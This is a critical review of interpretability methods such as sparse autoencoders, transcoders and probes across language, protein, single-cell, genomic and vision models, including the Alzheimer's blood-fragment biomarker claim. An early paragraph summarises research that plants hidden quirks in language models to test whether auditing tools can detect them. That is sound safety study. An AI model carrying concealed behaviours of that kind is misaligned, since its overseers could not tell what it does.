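Another option is to use the network's own behaviour as the standard. MIB, a benchmark described by Mueller (2025), scores a proposed circuit on how faithfully it reproduces what the full network does. This score requires no facts about the world. MIB also tests whether a method can locate a specific intermediate variable, such as the carried 1 in 12 + 9. That test requires a hypothesis about how the network solves the problem, so a poor score could mean that the hypothesis is wrong.

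Safety researchers often plant a behaviour instead of a circuit, by training a language model to have a hidden quirk and testing whether a tool can reveal it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined how much such tests depend on how the model was trained. They gave each small language model one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They produced 61 models using seven training methods, and another 96 by training models to imitate other models' outputs. Within each group, they matched how often the models showed the quirk.

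The four tools in the main comparison still did much better on some models than on others. Quirks were often harder to detect when they were mixed into the model's original training data, which is more realistic than adding them afterwards. Training by imitation generally made them much harder to detect. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of the main results. Researchers who plant a quirk know what the model does, but the training method affects how the model represents the quirk, so a high score on one set of models may not carry over to quirks that arise naturally.

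The most direct check on SAEs comes from a network built to have known parts. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each MLP had 8,192 neurons but could use only 8 at a time, which pushed each neuron to specialise. A second language model wrote a description of each neuron, then used the description to pick out the texts that activated that neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time for this network and 60.5% of the time for an ordinary network that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50%.

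Each neuron adds a known direction to the output of its layer, and these directions are the ground truth. The team trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, giving both the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which nobody would know in advance for a real network. For every true direction, they found the most similar one in the learned dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, where 1 would be a perfect match. Random directions would score about 0.24, because some of the 8,192 candidates in a 256-dimensional space will be fairly close by luck. So even with the correct settings, the SAE recovered some of the true structure but missed much of it.

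The transcoder had an advantage in this test because it uses the same formula as the sparse MLP it was trained to imitate, so in principle it could have copied the MLP exactly. The MLPs in ESM-2 and Geneformer don't limit how many neurons are active, and a transcoder trained on them can only approximate them. The answer key also covers the MLP but not attention, which did much of the computation in the methionine circuit. Still, this experiment could distinguish a fault in the SAE from a gap in what the network had learned, which the 6.2% result from Geneformer could not.

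## Whether the tools beat simpler methods

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be useful even if it misses many of a network's true directions, as long as it predicts or explains something that a simpler method can't. Its added value is the difference between its score and the best simpler method's score on the same data and labels. The right method to compare it with depends on the claim being tested.

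| Claim | Simpler method to compare with |
|---|---|
| The network learned this from its data | The same network with random weights |
| The SAE found meaningful directions | An SAE with random directions |
| Features describe the network better than its own parts do | Neurons or principal components |
| Features help to predict a property | A plain probe on the raw activations |
| Scientists get better answers | The field's standard method |

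A tool can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a predictor built on SAE features beats the usual database search for related proteins, but a plain probe on the same protein model does equally well. The predictor would still be useful to biologists, but its advantage over the database search would come from the protein model, not the SAE.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs with versions that could barely learn. They began with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. Each SAE had the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

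When all the directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs reconstructed about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some directions were thousands of times as common as others, all four designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

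That matters to biologists, who often care most about rare sites. It is less of a concern with InterProt, the ESMC dictionary and Kendiukhov's single-cell atlas, which all use TopK, than with the Evo 2 dictionary, which uses BatchTopK. SAEs also don't always lose rare features. The TopK SAE that Cohen and colleagues trained on a chemistry model had a nearly perfect feature for nitrate, which occurs in about 0.1% of molecules.

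Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and restricted some of them in one of three ways:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and the SAE learns only when to use them.
- Frozen encoder: the pattern that switches each feature on stays random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the dictionary.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the dictionary directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

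The soft-frozen SAEs performed nearly as well as the fully trained ones. With 160 active features, they reconstructed 79% of the variation, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAEs. Using only a written description of a feature, a language model identified which texts activated it with 88% accuracy for the soft-frozen SAEs and 90% for the fully trained ones. The two kinds were equally good for editing facts, such as changing the model's output to place Paris in Japan while keeping French as the language Parisians speak.

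However, the soft-frozen version is only partly random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to that value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space usually have a similarity close to zero, so reaching 0.6 takes a lot of learning. The strictly frozen versions are a cleaner test, and full training clearly beat them at rebuilding (85%, compared with 58% and 60%) and at editing facts (about 0.73, compared with roughly 0.6).

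Full training helped much less when the task was to find the feature that best predicts a concept, such as a text's language or its author's profession. At one sparsity setting, the SAE with a frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE both reached an accuracy of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match any concept by chance. This result matters to biologists because most of them grade SAEs by searching a large dictionary for the best match to each label. The team describes its findings as a criticism of the tests and not as a verdict against SAEs.

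In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures in SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs on language models. Two of them, which delete features and measure the damage to probes, could give worse scores the longer an SAE trained. One of those two also varied by 23% at one setting when Chanin reran it on the same SAE with different random seeds.

The better measures varied less between runs but still didn't reliably detect small differences. Chanin calculates that, on the test of predicting a concept from one feature, two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues highlight a smaller gap on that test, 0.72 for full training and 0.69 for a restricted SAE. Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants,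 and four of those measured only reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each round of training. The most reliable measure of quality was a version of an existing test expanded from five datasets to 113.

Scientists have copied designs such as BatchTopK and Matryoshka from a literature that relies on scores like these, so some of the improvements may be noise. Parsan and colleagues' protein study is consistent with this, since their Matryoshka and TopK SAEs matched the same number of Swiss-Prot concepts on the larger ESM-2.

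### The case for neurons

Two publications from Goodfire question the reason for using SAEs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition.

One of the main examples was InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that later researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. After this, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, those neurons should have combined unrelated things instead.

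Cammarata's preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B is that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative extreme of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. When a neuron seems to mix unrelated jobs, the way it developed often explains the connection. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether that counts as one job is a matter of judgement, and Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on where the line is drawn and on how many weak activations are included.

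*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) provides more systematic evidence from another Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so most of a neuron's effect comes when it fires strongly. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which a second model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a related subject. In a harder test, the team replaced a neuron with activations simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

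These results weaken the argument that researchers need SAEs because individual neurons can't be interpreted. They don't show that neurons are better than SAE features, and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

It is also unclear whether the results apply to protein models. In InterPLM, SAE features matched far more concepts than neurons did, but Simon and Zou used "neurons" to mean the columns of a layer's activations, which every part of the layer adds to. Tigges and colleagues use the word for the units inside the MLP, each of which has its own on-off behaviour. Simon and Zou didn't grade those units, so their results don't show whether the units are readable in ESM-2.

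### Steering with well-chosen features

SAEs did badly on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests how well different methods can make a language model bring a given concept into its answers. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that this was because people had chosen features by their labels, which language models had guessed from the features' activations.

They instead used labelled data to choose features. Users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, add tags such as "baseball" to posts. For each feature, the team measured the share of each post on which the feature was active, and used that share to predict the tags. They ranked the feature-tag pairs by a version of F1 that corrects for how common a tag is, removed features that had little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs for each site.

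A judge model scored the steered answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. AxBench combines the three with a harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{fluency}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{concept}}}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with a zero anywhere gets zero, so a method can't score well by repeating "baseball" endlessly. With the new selection, SAEs came close to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small addition to its weights, but they still did worse than asking the model to mention the concept.

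The comparison with LoRA somewhat favors the SAE, which was tested on concepts for which it was already known to have a good feature. But the study shows that bad feature labels can make an SAE look much worse than it is. Protein researchers are well placed to avoid that problem because they can use Swiss-Prot annotations the way Jørgensen and Hansen used tags. Prompting, the strongest competitor to SAEs on AxBench, also isn't available for ESM-2, because users can't ask the model in words for a more stable protein.

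### Controls in protein and cell models

As a control, InterPLM trained SAEs on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. This showed that the matches with Swiss-Prot depended on what ESM-2 had learned, and it remains one of the best controls in the scientific work. It can't show whether the SAE's own learning mattered. The frozen-decoder control would test that by keeping the trained network and randomising the SAE's dictionary.

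That test would be easy to run. InterPLM's SAEs have 32 features for every dimension, the same ratio that Korznikov and colleagues used. In its best layer, the SAE matched 143 concepts. If a random dictionary on the trained ESM-2 matched 130, most of the SAE's result would be due to ESM-2 and the search for the best match. If it matched only 20, most of the result would be due to training the SAE.

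In cell models, the most striking comparison with a simpler method is Kendiukhov's finding that singular value decomposition (SVD) misses 99.8% of Geneformer's SAE features. Besides using only SVD's 50 strongest patterns in each layer, the study compared each feature with one pattern at a time, so a feature could fail to match even if the patterns contained all of it. Suppose a feature points equally along three of them. Its cosine similarity with each is

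$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58$$

which is below the cut-off of 0.7, so SVD has "missed" it. Yet the three patterns together rebuild it exactly.

The 99.8% figure therefore shows that SAE features and the strongest SVD patterns point in different directions, as expected from the way SAEs are designed. It doesn't show that SVD loses the information or that the SAE's version is more useful. A better test would be to train the same probe on both and compare how well each predicts something, such as a cell's type. When Balaji and colleagues ran this kind of test on molecules, SAE features had a small advantage over neurons, the simpler method.

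### Predicting what enzymes do

Hu, Cheng and colleagues compared ESMC features with BLASTp, the standard tool that biologists use every day, for classifying enzymes. They took 4,868 microbial enzymes from Swiss-Prot, divided into 161 classes by the reaction they speed up. They averaged the strengths of the 16,384 ESMC features for each protein, then trained a linear classifier on these averages. BLASTp finds the most similar known protein and copies its class. A cruder baseline used only which three-amino-acid sequences a protein contains.

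| Method | Correct class ranked first | Correct class in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Three-letter stretches | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| SAE features, on or off | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| SAE features, on or off plus strengths | 85.6% | 90.5% |

Most of BLASTp's misses were among the 123 of 974 test proteins for which it found no relative. It ranked the correct class first for about 92% of the other 851. For the 123 without a relative, the on-or-off SAE features put the correct class in the top five 62.1% of the time. A biologist could run BLASTp first and use these features only when it finds no relative. That combination would put the correct class in the top five for about 90.5% of all the proteins, the same as the best SAE method alone.

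The study's more detailed figures are inconsistent with its main results. Hu and colleagues report that 61% of the test proteins had very little similarity to the training set, and that the on-or-off features put the correct class in the top five for 65.6% of that group. Even if the features had reached 95.5%, their best result for any group, on all the remaining proteins, the total would be about 77%, well below the 88.5% in the main results. Either one set of numbers is wrong or the two sets describe different proteins.

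In a harder test, the team removed one of 60 classes from the training data and tested predictions of which of seven broad types of reaction was involved. Predictions from the SAE features were right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the three-letter stretches. Hu and colleagues put chance at 14.3%, or one in seven, but hydrolases make up 23% of the enzymes, so always guessing "hydrolase" might do considerably better. They give no BLASTp score for this test.

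Hu and colleagues write that sparse features can match or exceed ESMC's ordinary activations, but they didn't train a classifier on those activations, the 2,560 numbers that the SAE takes as input. Adams and colleagues had found that probes on SAE features and on ordinary activations performed about equally well for ESM-2. If the same is true for ESMC, the accuracy comes from the protein model, and the SAE adds a description of each number the classifier uses.

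Those descriptions are useful but explain only part of the prediction. The most informative feature for hydrolases corresponds to the catalytic machinery typical of one large family of them. This makes biochemical sense, but knowing whether the feature is active removes at most about 5% of the uncertainty over whether an enzyme is a hydrolase. The classifier gets the rest of its information from many other features, so a biologist who reads only the top few will get too simple an account of how it makes predictions.

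### An algorithm taken out of scGPT

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, went beyond reading features and tried to extract a working method from the network. Blood cells develop from stem cells along branching paths, and biologists want to order cells along those paths from a snapshot of gene activity. AI agents first searched scGPT for structures that matched biological processes and rejected dozens of candidates before finding one that matched blood development.

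The extracted method has three steps. It multiplies a cell's measurements for 1,200 genes, $x$, by matrices taken from scGPT's attention heads and averaged over early, middle and late layers:

$$f(x) = \big[\,x(A_{\text{early}} - A_{\text{mid}}),\; x(A_{\text{mid}} - A_{\text{late}})\,\big]$$

An "adaptor" then reduces these 2,400 numbers to 10. Kendiukhov trained it so that the distance between two cells in the 10-number space reflects how many developmental steps separate their types in a standard hierarchy. Small probes use the 10 numbers to classify cells, and no step uses an SAE.

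The main benchmark used cells that were not in the training data. It included Palantir and DPT, which order cells by following gradual changes in gene activity, and scVI, a neural network that compresses each cell's measurements.

| Task | Extracted method | Best established method or simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering cells by development (correlation) | 0.439 | 0.331 (Palantir) |
| Telling two kinds of T cell apart (AUROC) | 0.867 | 0.849 (scVI) |
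| Telling monocytes from macrophages (AUROC) | 0.951 | 0.947 (DPT) |
| Finding the branch (balanced accuracy) | 0.828 | 0.826 (raw gene activity) |
| Finding the branch (F1) | 0.584 | 0.621 (Palantir) |
| Finding the exact stage (balanced accuracy) | 0.552 | 0.567 (raw gene activity) |
| Finding the exact stage (F1) | 0.216 | 0.242 (Palantir) |

The extracted method's one large win is on ordering cells, the task closest to the adaptor's training. The adaptor's training target was the number of steps between cell types in the developmental hierarchy, and the test measures agreement with a cell's depth in such a hierarchy. Palantir, DPT and scVI had no such training. The correlations also ignore direction, so a method gets full credit even if it places mature cells first and stem cells last. When direction counts, the extracted method's average drops to 0.249, though the established methods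 fall to around zero or slightly below.

The $p$-values are extremely small, but they come from 88 splits of the data that reused just 15 test donors. Kendiukhov acknowledges that this limits the splits' independence.

It is unclear how much scGPT contributed. Multiplying by its fixed matrices is linear, and so is the adaptor, so each of the 10 final numbers is a weighted sum of the 1,200 gene measurements plus a constant. An adaptor trained directly on the gene measurements could in principle learn the same sums. scGPT's matrices may still help by guiding the adaptor towards good sums when it has few cells to learn from. A researcher could test this by training the same adaptor on raw gene activity or by replacing scGPT's matrices with random ones, but the main comparisons include neither test.

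Kendiukhov ran two related controls. Compared with the extracted method, a small neural network trained on raw gene activity was better at finding the exact stage but worse at separating similar cell types, with an AUROC of about 0.83 for the T cells against 0.856. A larger network trained on scGPT's own output for each cell was worse than the extracted method on six of eight measures and took about 34 times as long to run. The extracted method is therefore a better way to use scGPT for this purpose than the usual one of training a network on its output. But neither network had the developmental distances to train on, so these controls don't separate the value of scGPT's matrices from that of those labels.

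The method could also be made much smaller. A single one of scGPT's 96 attention heads, in layer 2, matched the averaged version on all eight classification measures. Kendiukhov then broke that head's matrix into 64 simpler parts and removed each in turn. The four most important parts accounted for 66.2% of the total damage, and their top genes pointed to recognisable groups of blood cells. Keeping only those four, however, reduced accuracy at finding the branch from 0.820 to 0.572.

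### Scoring disease variants with EVEE

A plain probe produced the highest score in any of these comparisons. Geneticists look up a patient's DNA variants in ClinVar, a database of their effects on health, but most entries are labelled "uncertain significance". Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes EVEE, a project with the Mayo Clinic to predict which variants cause disease. EVEE runs Evo 2 on the normal and the altered DNA, and the probe classifies each variant using the difference between the two sets of activations. On 839,000 single-letter variants, the probe's AUROC was 0.997, meaning that it scored a disease-causing variant higher than a harmless one in 997 of 1,000 random pairs.

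An overall AUROC like this can be misleading when the variants are of different types. Some changes insert an early stop signal that cuts the protein short, and these are often harmful. Others, called synonymous, leave the protein's amino acids unchanged and are usually harmless. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 of each:

| Type | Harmful | Harmless | Score given to every variant |
|---|---|---|---|
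| Early stop | 950 | 50 | 0.9 |
| Synonymous | 10 | 990 | 0.1 |

This classifier knows nothing except the type. Within each type it gives every variant the same score, so its AUROC there is 0.5, no better than chance. But most pairs of a harmful and a harmless variant consist of an early stop and a synonymous change, and it ranks all of those correctly. With ties counted as half, its overall AUROC is

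$$\frac{950 \times 990 + \tfrac{1}{2}(950 \times 50 + 10 \times 990)}{960 \times 1{,}040} \approx 0.97$$

A doctor rarely needs help with those easy pairs. The hard cases are often missense variants, which swap one amino acid for another and may or may not matter.

*Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions* (Lu, Lin and Brandes, 2026) evaluated leading models and found that their scores are inflated because harmful variants are much more common in some genomic contexts than in others. For example, Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update on how people have used the model, reports that the model's AUROC for classifying variants in farm animals was 0.921 when the test ignored variant type and 0.844 when it matched types.

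Goodfire reports that EVEE's probe beat existing tools across variant types, but its article gives a separate score only for short insertions and deletions, not for missense, synonymous or splicing variants. The probe scored 0.991 on these insertions and deletions without having trained on them. Even that category is mixed, since some insertions and deletions change the rest of the protein's sequence while others add or remove a single amino acid.

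Goodfire's similar probe on the protein model ESM-C gives a rough idea of how much harder missense variants are. *MAPS*, a write-up by ching-goodfire, reports AUROCs of 0.944 to 0.946 on 12,565 missense variants from proteins unrelated to those in the training set. That is a good result, but the probe misranks about 55 in 1,000 pairs, compared with 3 in 1,000. It uses a different model and different data, so EVEE's missense score could be higher or lower.

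Performance can also fall within a single gene, where knowing which genes are dangerous doesn't help a classifier. *Beyond the Black Box*, a study of variants in the blood-vessel gene ACVRL1, used Evo 2 without a probe, scoring each variant by how much it lowered the model's probability for the DNA sequence. On 39 variants that several tools could score, Evo 2 had an AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.935 for AlphaMissense, a protein-based tool, and 0.847 for CADD, which combines over 100 kinds of annotation. These figures are very uncertain because the set had only 11 harmless variants, and EVEE's trained probe might do much better. Goodfire tested that probe on laboratory measurements of the effects of many mutations in four genes, including BRCA1, and reports that its performance carried over.

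The *EVEE* dataset (2026) lists the type, clinical label and score for each of 4.25 million ClinVar variants, so anyone can calculate the AUROC for each variant type after excluding the variants used to train the probe.

EVEE also generates explanations for its predictions. Further probes estimate how a variant affects known elements such as splice sites and protein domains, and a language model turns the results into a paragraph. Goodfire did compare these explanations with simpler ones, written from only the variant's basic database information. On 154 well-studied variants, another language model rated the probe-based explanations 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for the simpler ones. Adding the probe results therefore improved the ratings, but a language model's rating is weak evidence that a proposed mechanism is correct.

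Neither EVEE nor the MatterGen search that steers crystals towards a chosen band gap uses an SAE. Both rely on probes trained for a known target, which is an advantage when the aim is to predict that target. Goodfire notes that EVEE's explanations can therefore only draw on mechanisms that biologists have already named, and suggests that researchers could use SAEs to look for others.

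## Discovery, rediscovery and laboratory feedback

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so in principle it can find a pattern that no biologist has described. Simon and Zou hoped that features of protein models would open "new avenues for experimental investigation". Papers that report discoveries of this kind use the word for results of at least four grades:

- Rediscovery: the tool finds a concept that scientists already knew, without having had it as a label.
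- Lead: the tool picks out one hypothesis from the many that researchers could have tested.
- Confirmed prediction: the hypothesis holds in data that played no part in producing it.
- Experimental confirmation: researchers change something in a cell, or make a new molecule or material, and the outcome agrees with the hypothesis.

A rediscovery can be well supported without adding to what biologists know. Evo 2's prophage feature, for example, worked fairly well on genomes its discoverers had not examined, but biologists already knew about prophages. The other three grades apply to claims that nobody had already established.

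### Rediscovery in photographs of animals

A new finding can't be checked against existing labels, so Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how many known concepts an SAE finds without being given labels for them. They used DINOv3, a vision network that computes a list of numbers for each small patch of an image, and trained SAEs with 16,384 features on those lists.

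The researchers began with images of everyday scenes in which annotators had already outlined objects such as people and toilets. For each type of object, they looked for the single feature that best predicted which image patches belonged to it. They scored the match by average precision, which combines the precision at every cut-off for counting a feature as "on", and counted an object type as found if the score reached 0.3.

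| Method | Mean average precision | Object types found |
|---|---|---|
| k-means (sorts patches into 16,384 groups) | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| SemiNMF (an older dictionary method) | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| L1 SAE | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 0.389 | 57.6% |

The number of candidates can't explain the whole gap, because k-means had as many groups as the SAEs had features and did worst. However, k-means beat the L1 SAE on one measure, the purity of each feature's 16 strongest patches (0.795 compared with 0.748). None of these baselines is an SAE with random directions, the control that Korznikov and colleagues used on language models.

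The team then trained SAEs on 56,300 photographs of fish and tested them on 4,600 others in which people had marked ten body parts. By the same standard, the SAE found seven of the ten. Parts that covered many patches were much easier to find than rare ones. This is a problem for discovery because a structure biologists have overlooked is more likely to be rare than common.

The hardest test used *Heliconius* butterflies. Two species, *H. erato* and *H. melpomene*, have evolved to look almost identical, and specialists tell them apart by small differences in the wings. Beattie and colleagues took each feature's highest activation in a photograph and ranked the features by

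$$\text{selectivity} = 2\,\lvert \text{AUROC} - 0.5 \rvert$$

where the AUROC measures how well the feature separates the two species. If a feature is stronger in *erato* in 90% of pairs, its selectivity is 0.8. The ranking uses the species labels, but nobody told the SAE which parts of the wing to compare.

A butterfly specialist on the team examined the top five features for each of three pairs of lookalike subspecies. In each pair, three to five of the features, including the top one, matched known distinguishing traits, such as the hindwing fringe or the position of a red patch. One feature also revealed a labelling error, because the photograph that ranked highest on it was an *erato* labelled as *melpomene*. It would help to know how many randomly chosen features the specialist would also have matched to a known trait.

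Up to two of the five features in a pair matched no known trait. Such a feature could be a real difference that specialists have missed or an irrelevant one, such as the lighting in one collection's photographs. A rediscovery test can't separate these cases, so Beattie and colleagues describe their work as validating an instrument and leave new discoveries to future research.

The results influenced how the researchers used the tool. They chose the SAE design for the fish based on its scores on everyday scenes, and the butterfly rankings showed that an earlier layer of DINOv3 worked better than the last one.

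### A blood signal for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire and Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, have made one of the most ambitious claims to a new finding. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) described how they had examined the internal workings of a network that detects Alzheimer's from blood.

Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where it circulates in short fragments. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, and enzymes tend to cut it between the spools. Many fragments are therefore about 167 letters long, with 147 letters from around the spool and the rest from the stretch between spools. DNA also carries chemical tags called methyl groups, in patterns that differ between cell types. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, so the team expected methylation to be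 the main signal.

The network, Pleiades, learned from 1.9 trillion tokens, each a DNA letter or a methyl tag. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* introduced it in three sizes, and Goodfire studied the largest, which has 7 billion parameters. A second network diagnoses patients by combining Pleiades' activations for the fragments into a summary of each genome region, then combining those summaries into one for the patient. Prima Mente trained this classifier on blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the two groups were similar in age and sex.

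The investigation had four steps.

1. Goodfire trained probes on Pleiades' last layer. They could predict a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but were worse at predicting where in the genome it came from.
2. It trained a BatchTopK SAE on the same layer, then worked backwards from the diagnosis to estimate each feature's contribution. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length.
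3. It plotted the activations in three dimensions. They formed a U-shaped curve ordered by fragment length, and Goodfire looked for lengths at which the curve bent unusually.
4. It built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths alone.

The third step, in which Goodfire connects the shape of the curve to nucleosomes, adds little because its article describes 167 letters as a point of minimum curvature in one passage and as a peak in another.

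For the simple classifier, Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions, including the median and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core. This gave 2,478 candidate measures. Goodfire then resampled the 81 people 100 times, selected useful measures each time, and kept the 11 selected in at least 90 of the resamples. A logistic regression, which has the same formula as a linear probe, combined these 11 into one score.

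Goodfire then tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate group, OPTIMA. The company also applied the same selection procedure to measures of methylation and estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

| Measures used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
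| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

### Why 25 people leave the question open

The AUROC interval for fragment length includes both 0.56, which would make the test nearly useless, and 0.95, which would make it excellent.

The interval is this wide because each person can noticeably change the AUROC. Suppose 13 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's and 12 didn't. That gives 13 × 12 = 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, with each patient in 12 of them. If one patient moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUROC would fall by 12/156, or about 0.08. The interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, so narrowing it from 0.39 to 0.10 would take about 380 people.

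The comparison with methylation is also uncertain. Fragment length scored 0.23 higher, but if the errors in the two scores were independent, the interval for that difference would run from about −0.09 to 0.55. The real interval may be narrower, because the same 25 people took both tests. The gain from adding the other measures to fragment length, from 0.78 to 0.84, is weaker still. In the example, it amounts to about nine pairs, and each patient appears in more pairs than that.

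Resampling the training group doesn't solve this problem, because every resample draws on the same 81 people and a coincidence among them can appear in all 100 draws. The OPTIMA group does protect against chance, but Goodfire used it to compare six sets of measures, which biases the best of the six scores slightly upward.

Goodfire also ran its final classifier on a Parkinson's disease dataset, where it scored 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). Goodfire suggests that the signal may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that failed to work on another laboratory's samples would also score about 0.5. Testing it on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's samples that one laboratory had processed together would distinguish between the two explanations.

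### Storage, meals and other illnesses

Even a precise AUROC would not show that the disease causes the difference in fragment length, because length also depends on how the blood is handled and when the patient last ate. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* compared seven DNA extraction kits and found that fragment size varied significantly between them. In 219 clinical samples, fragments were shorter in plasma processed immediately than in archived plasma, which suggests that DNA from burst blood cells had leaked into the archived samples. *Impact of Long-Term Plasma Storage on Cell-Free DNA Epigenetic Biomarker Studies* found contamination with DNA from intact genomes in 635 of 1,070 samples, and more contamination after longer storage. According to a review by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*,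 the share of short fragments rises within half an hour of a meal and has fallen again two hours later.

Some variables have little measurable effect. The comparison of extraction kits also compared three ways of collecting blood from 23 healthy volunteers and found no significant difference in fragment size. *The effect of pre-analytical and physiological variables on cell-free DNA fragmentation* likewise reports that some conditions had minimal influence on fragment-based methods, though it treats clear records of such factors as necessary for clinical use.

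Sample handling would mislead the classifier only if it differed between patients and healthy people, for instance because a clinic stored patients' blood for longer. To guard against differences between batches, Goodfire replaced each measurement with its rank among the regions of the same person's genome. If three regions have median lengths of 160, 165 and 170, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and a storage effect that adds 5 letters to every median would not change them. But leaked DNA may affect some regions more than others. If it added 15 letters to the first median and 2 to each of the others, the medians would be 175, 167 and 172, and the ranks would change to 3, 1 and 2.

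The second group of patients makes this explanation less likely, because handling would have to differ between patients and healthy people in a similar way in both groups. But with a lower limit of 0.56, there isn't much evidence of success in the second group.

Other illnesses could also explain the classifier's results. Adleff, Annapragada and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, examined 1,576 people and found changes in fragment patterns across many conditions, including vascular and autoimmune disease. If the Alzheimer's patients also had more vascular disease than the healthy group, the classifier might be detecting that. However, Adleff and colleagues' classifier for liver disease responded only weakly to other diseases, so fragment patterns can be fairly specific.

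Goodfire acknowledges most of these limits. It writes that interpretability can identify the signal driving a prediction, but not whether that signal reflects biology or an artefact of data collection. Even a signal that held up in thousands of people could predict an outcome without explaining it, like the barometer that Posner and colleagues mention, which falls before a storm.

### Whether a direct analysis could have found the signal

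Researchers can measure the length of DNA fragments without a neural network. In *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients*, Cui, Du and colleagues (2020) sequenced blood DNA from 48 stroke patients and 20 healthy people and compared the fragment lengths directly.

Researchers had also looked for differences in fragment length in Alzheimer's. The 2025 review of fragment research, published about five months before Goodfire's article, describes an exploratory study in which patients had significantly lower concentrations of fragments around 166 and 500 letters long. Goodfire writes that the "systematic application" of fragment analysis to Alzheimer's had not been explored, which may be true, but the idea that fragment lengths differ in the disease was not new.

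*Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* also reports a larger direct analysis, a study of 645 older people in which fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's without an interpretability tool. It probably shares patients with Adleff and colleagues' study, since both followed survival in two groups of nearly identical size (570 or 571 people, and 231). The order of events is a little hard to establish, because Goodfire's article came out in January, but Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Based Liquid Biopsy May Detect Liver Fibrosis, Cirrhosis and Chronic Disease Signals* (2026) described Adleff's study, from March 2026, as the first systematic use of the technology for chronic diseases other than cancer.

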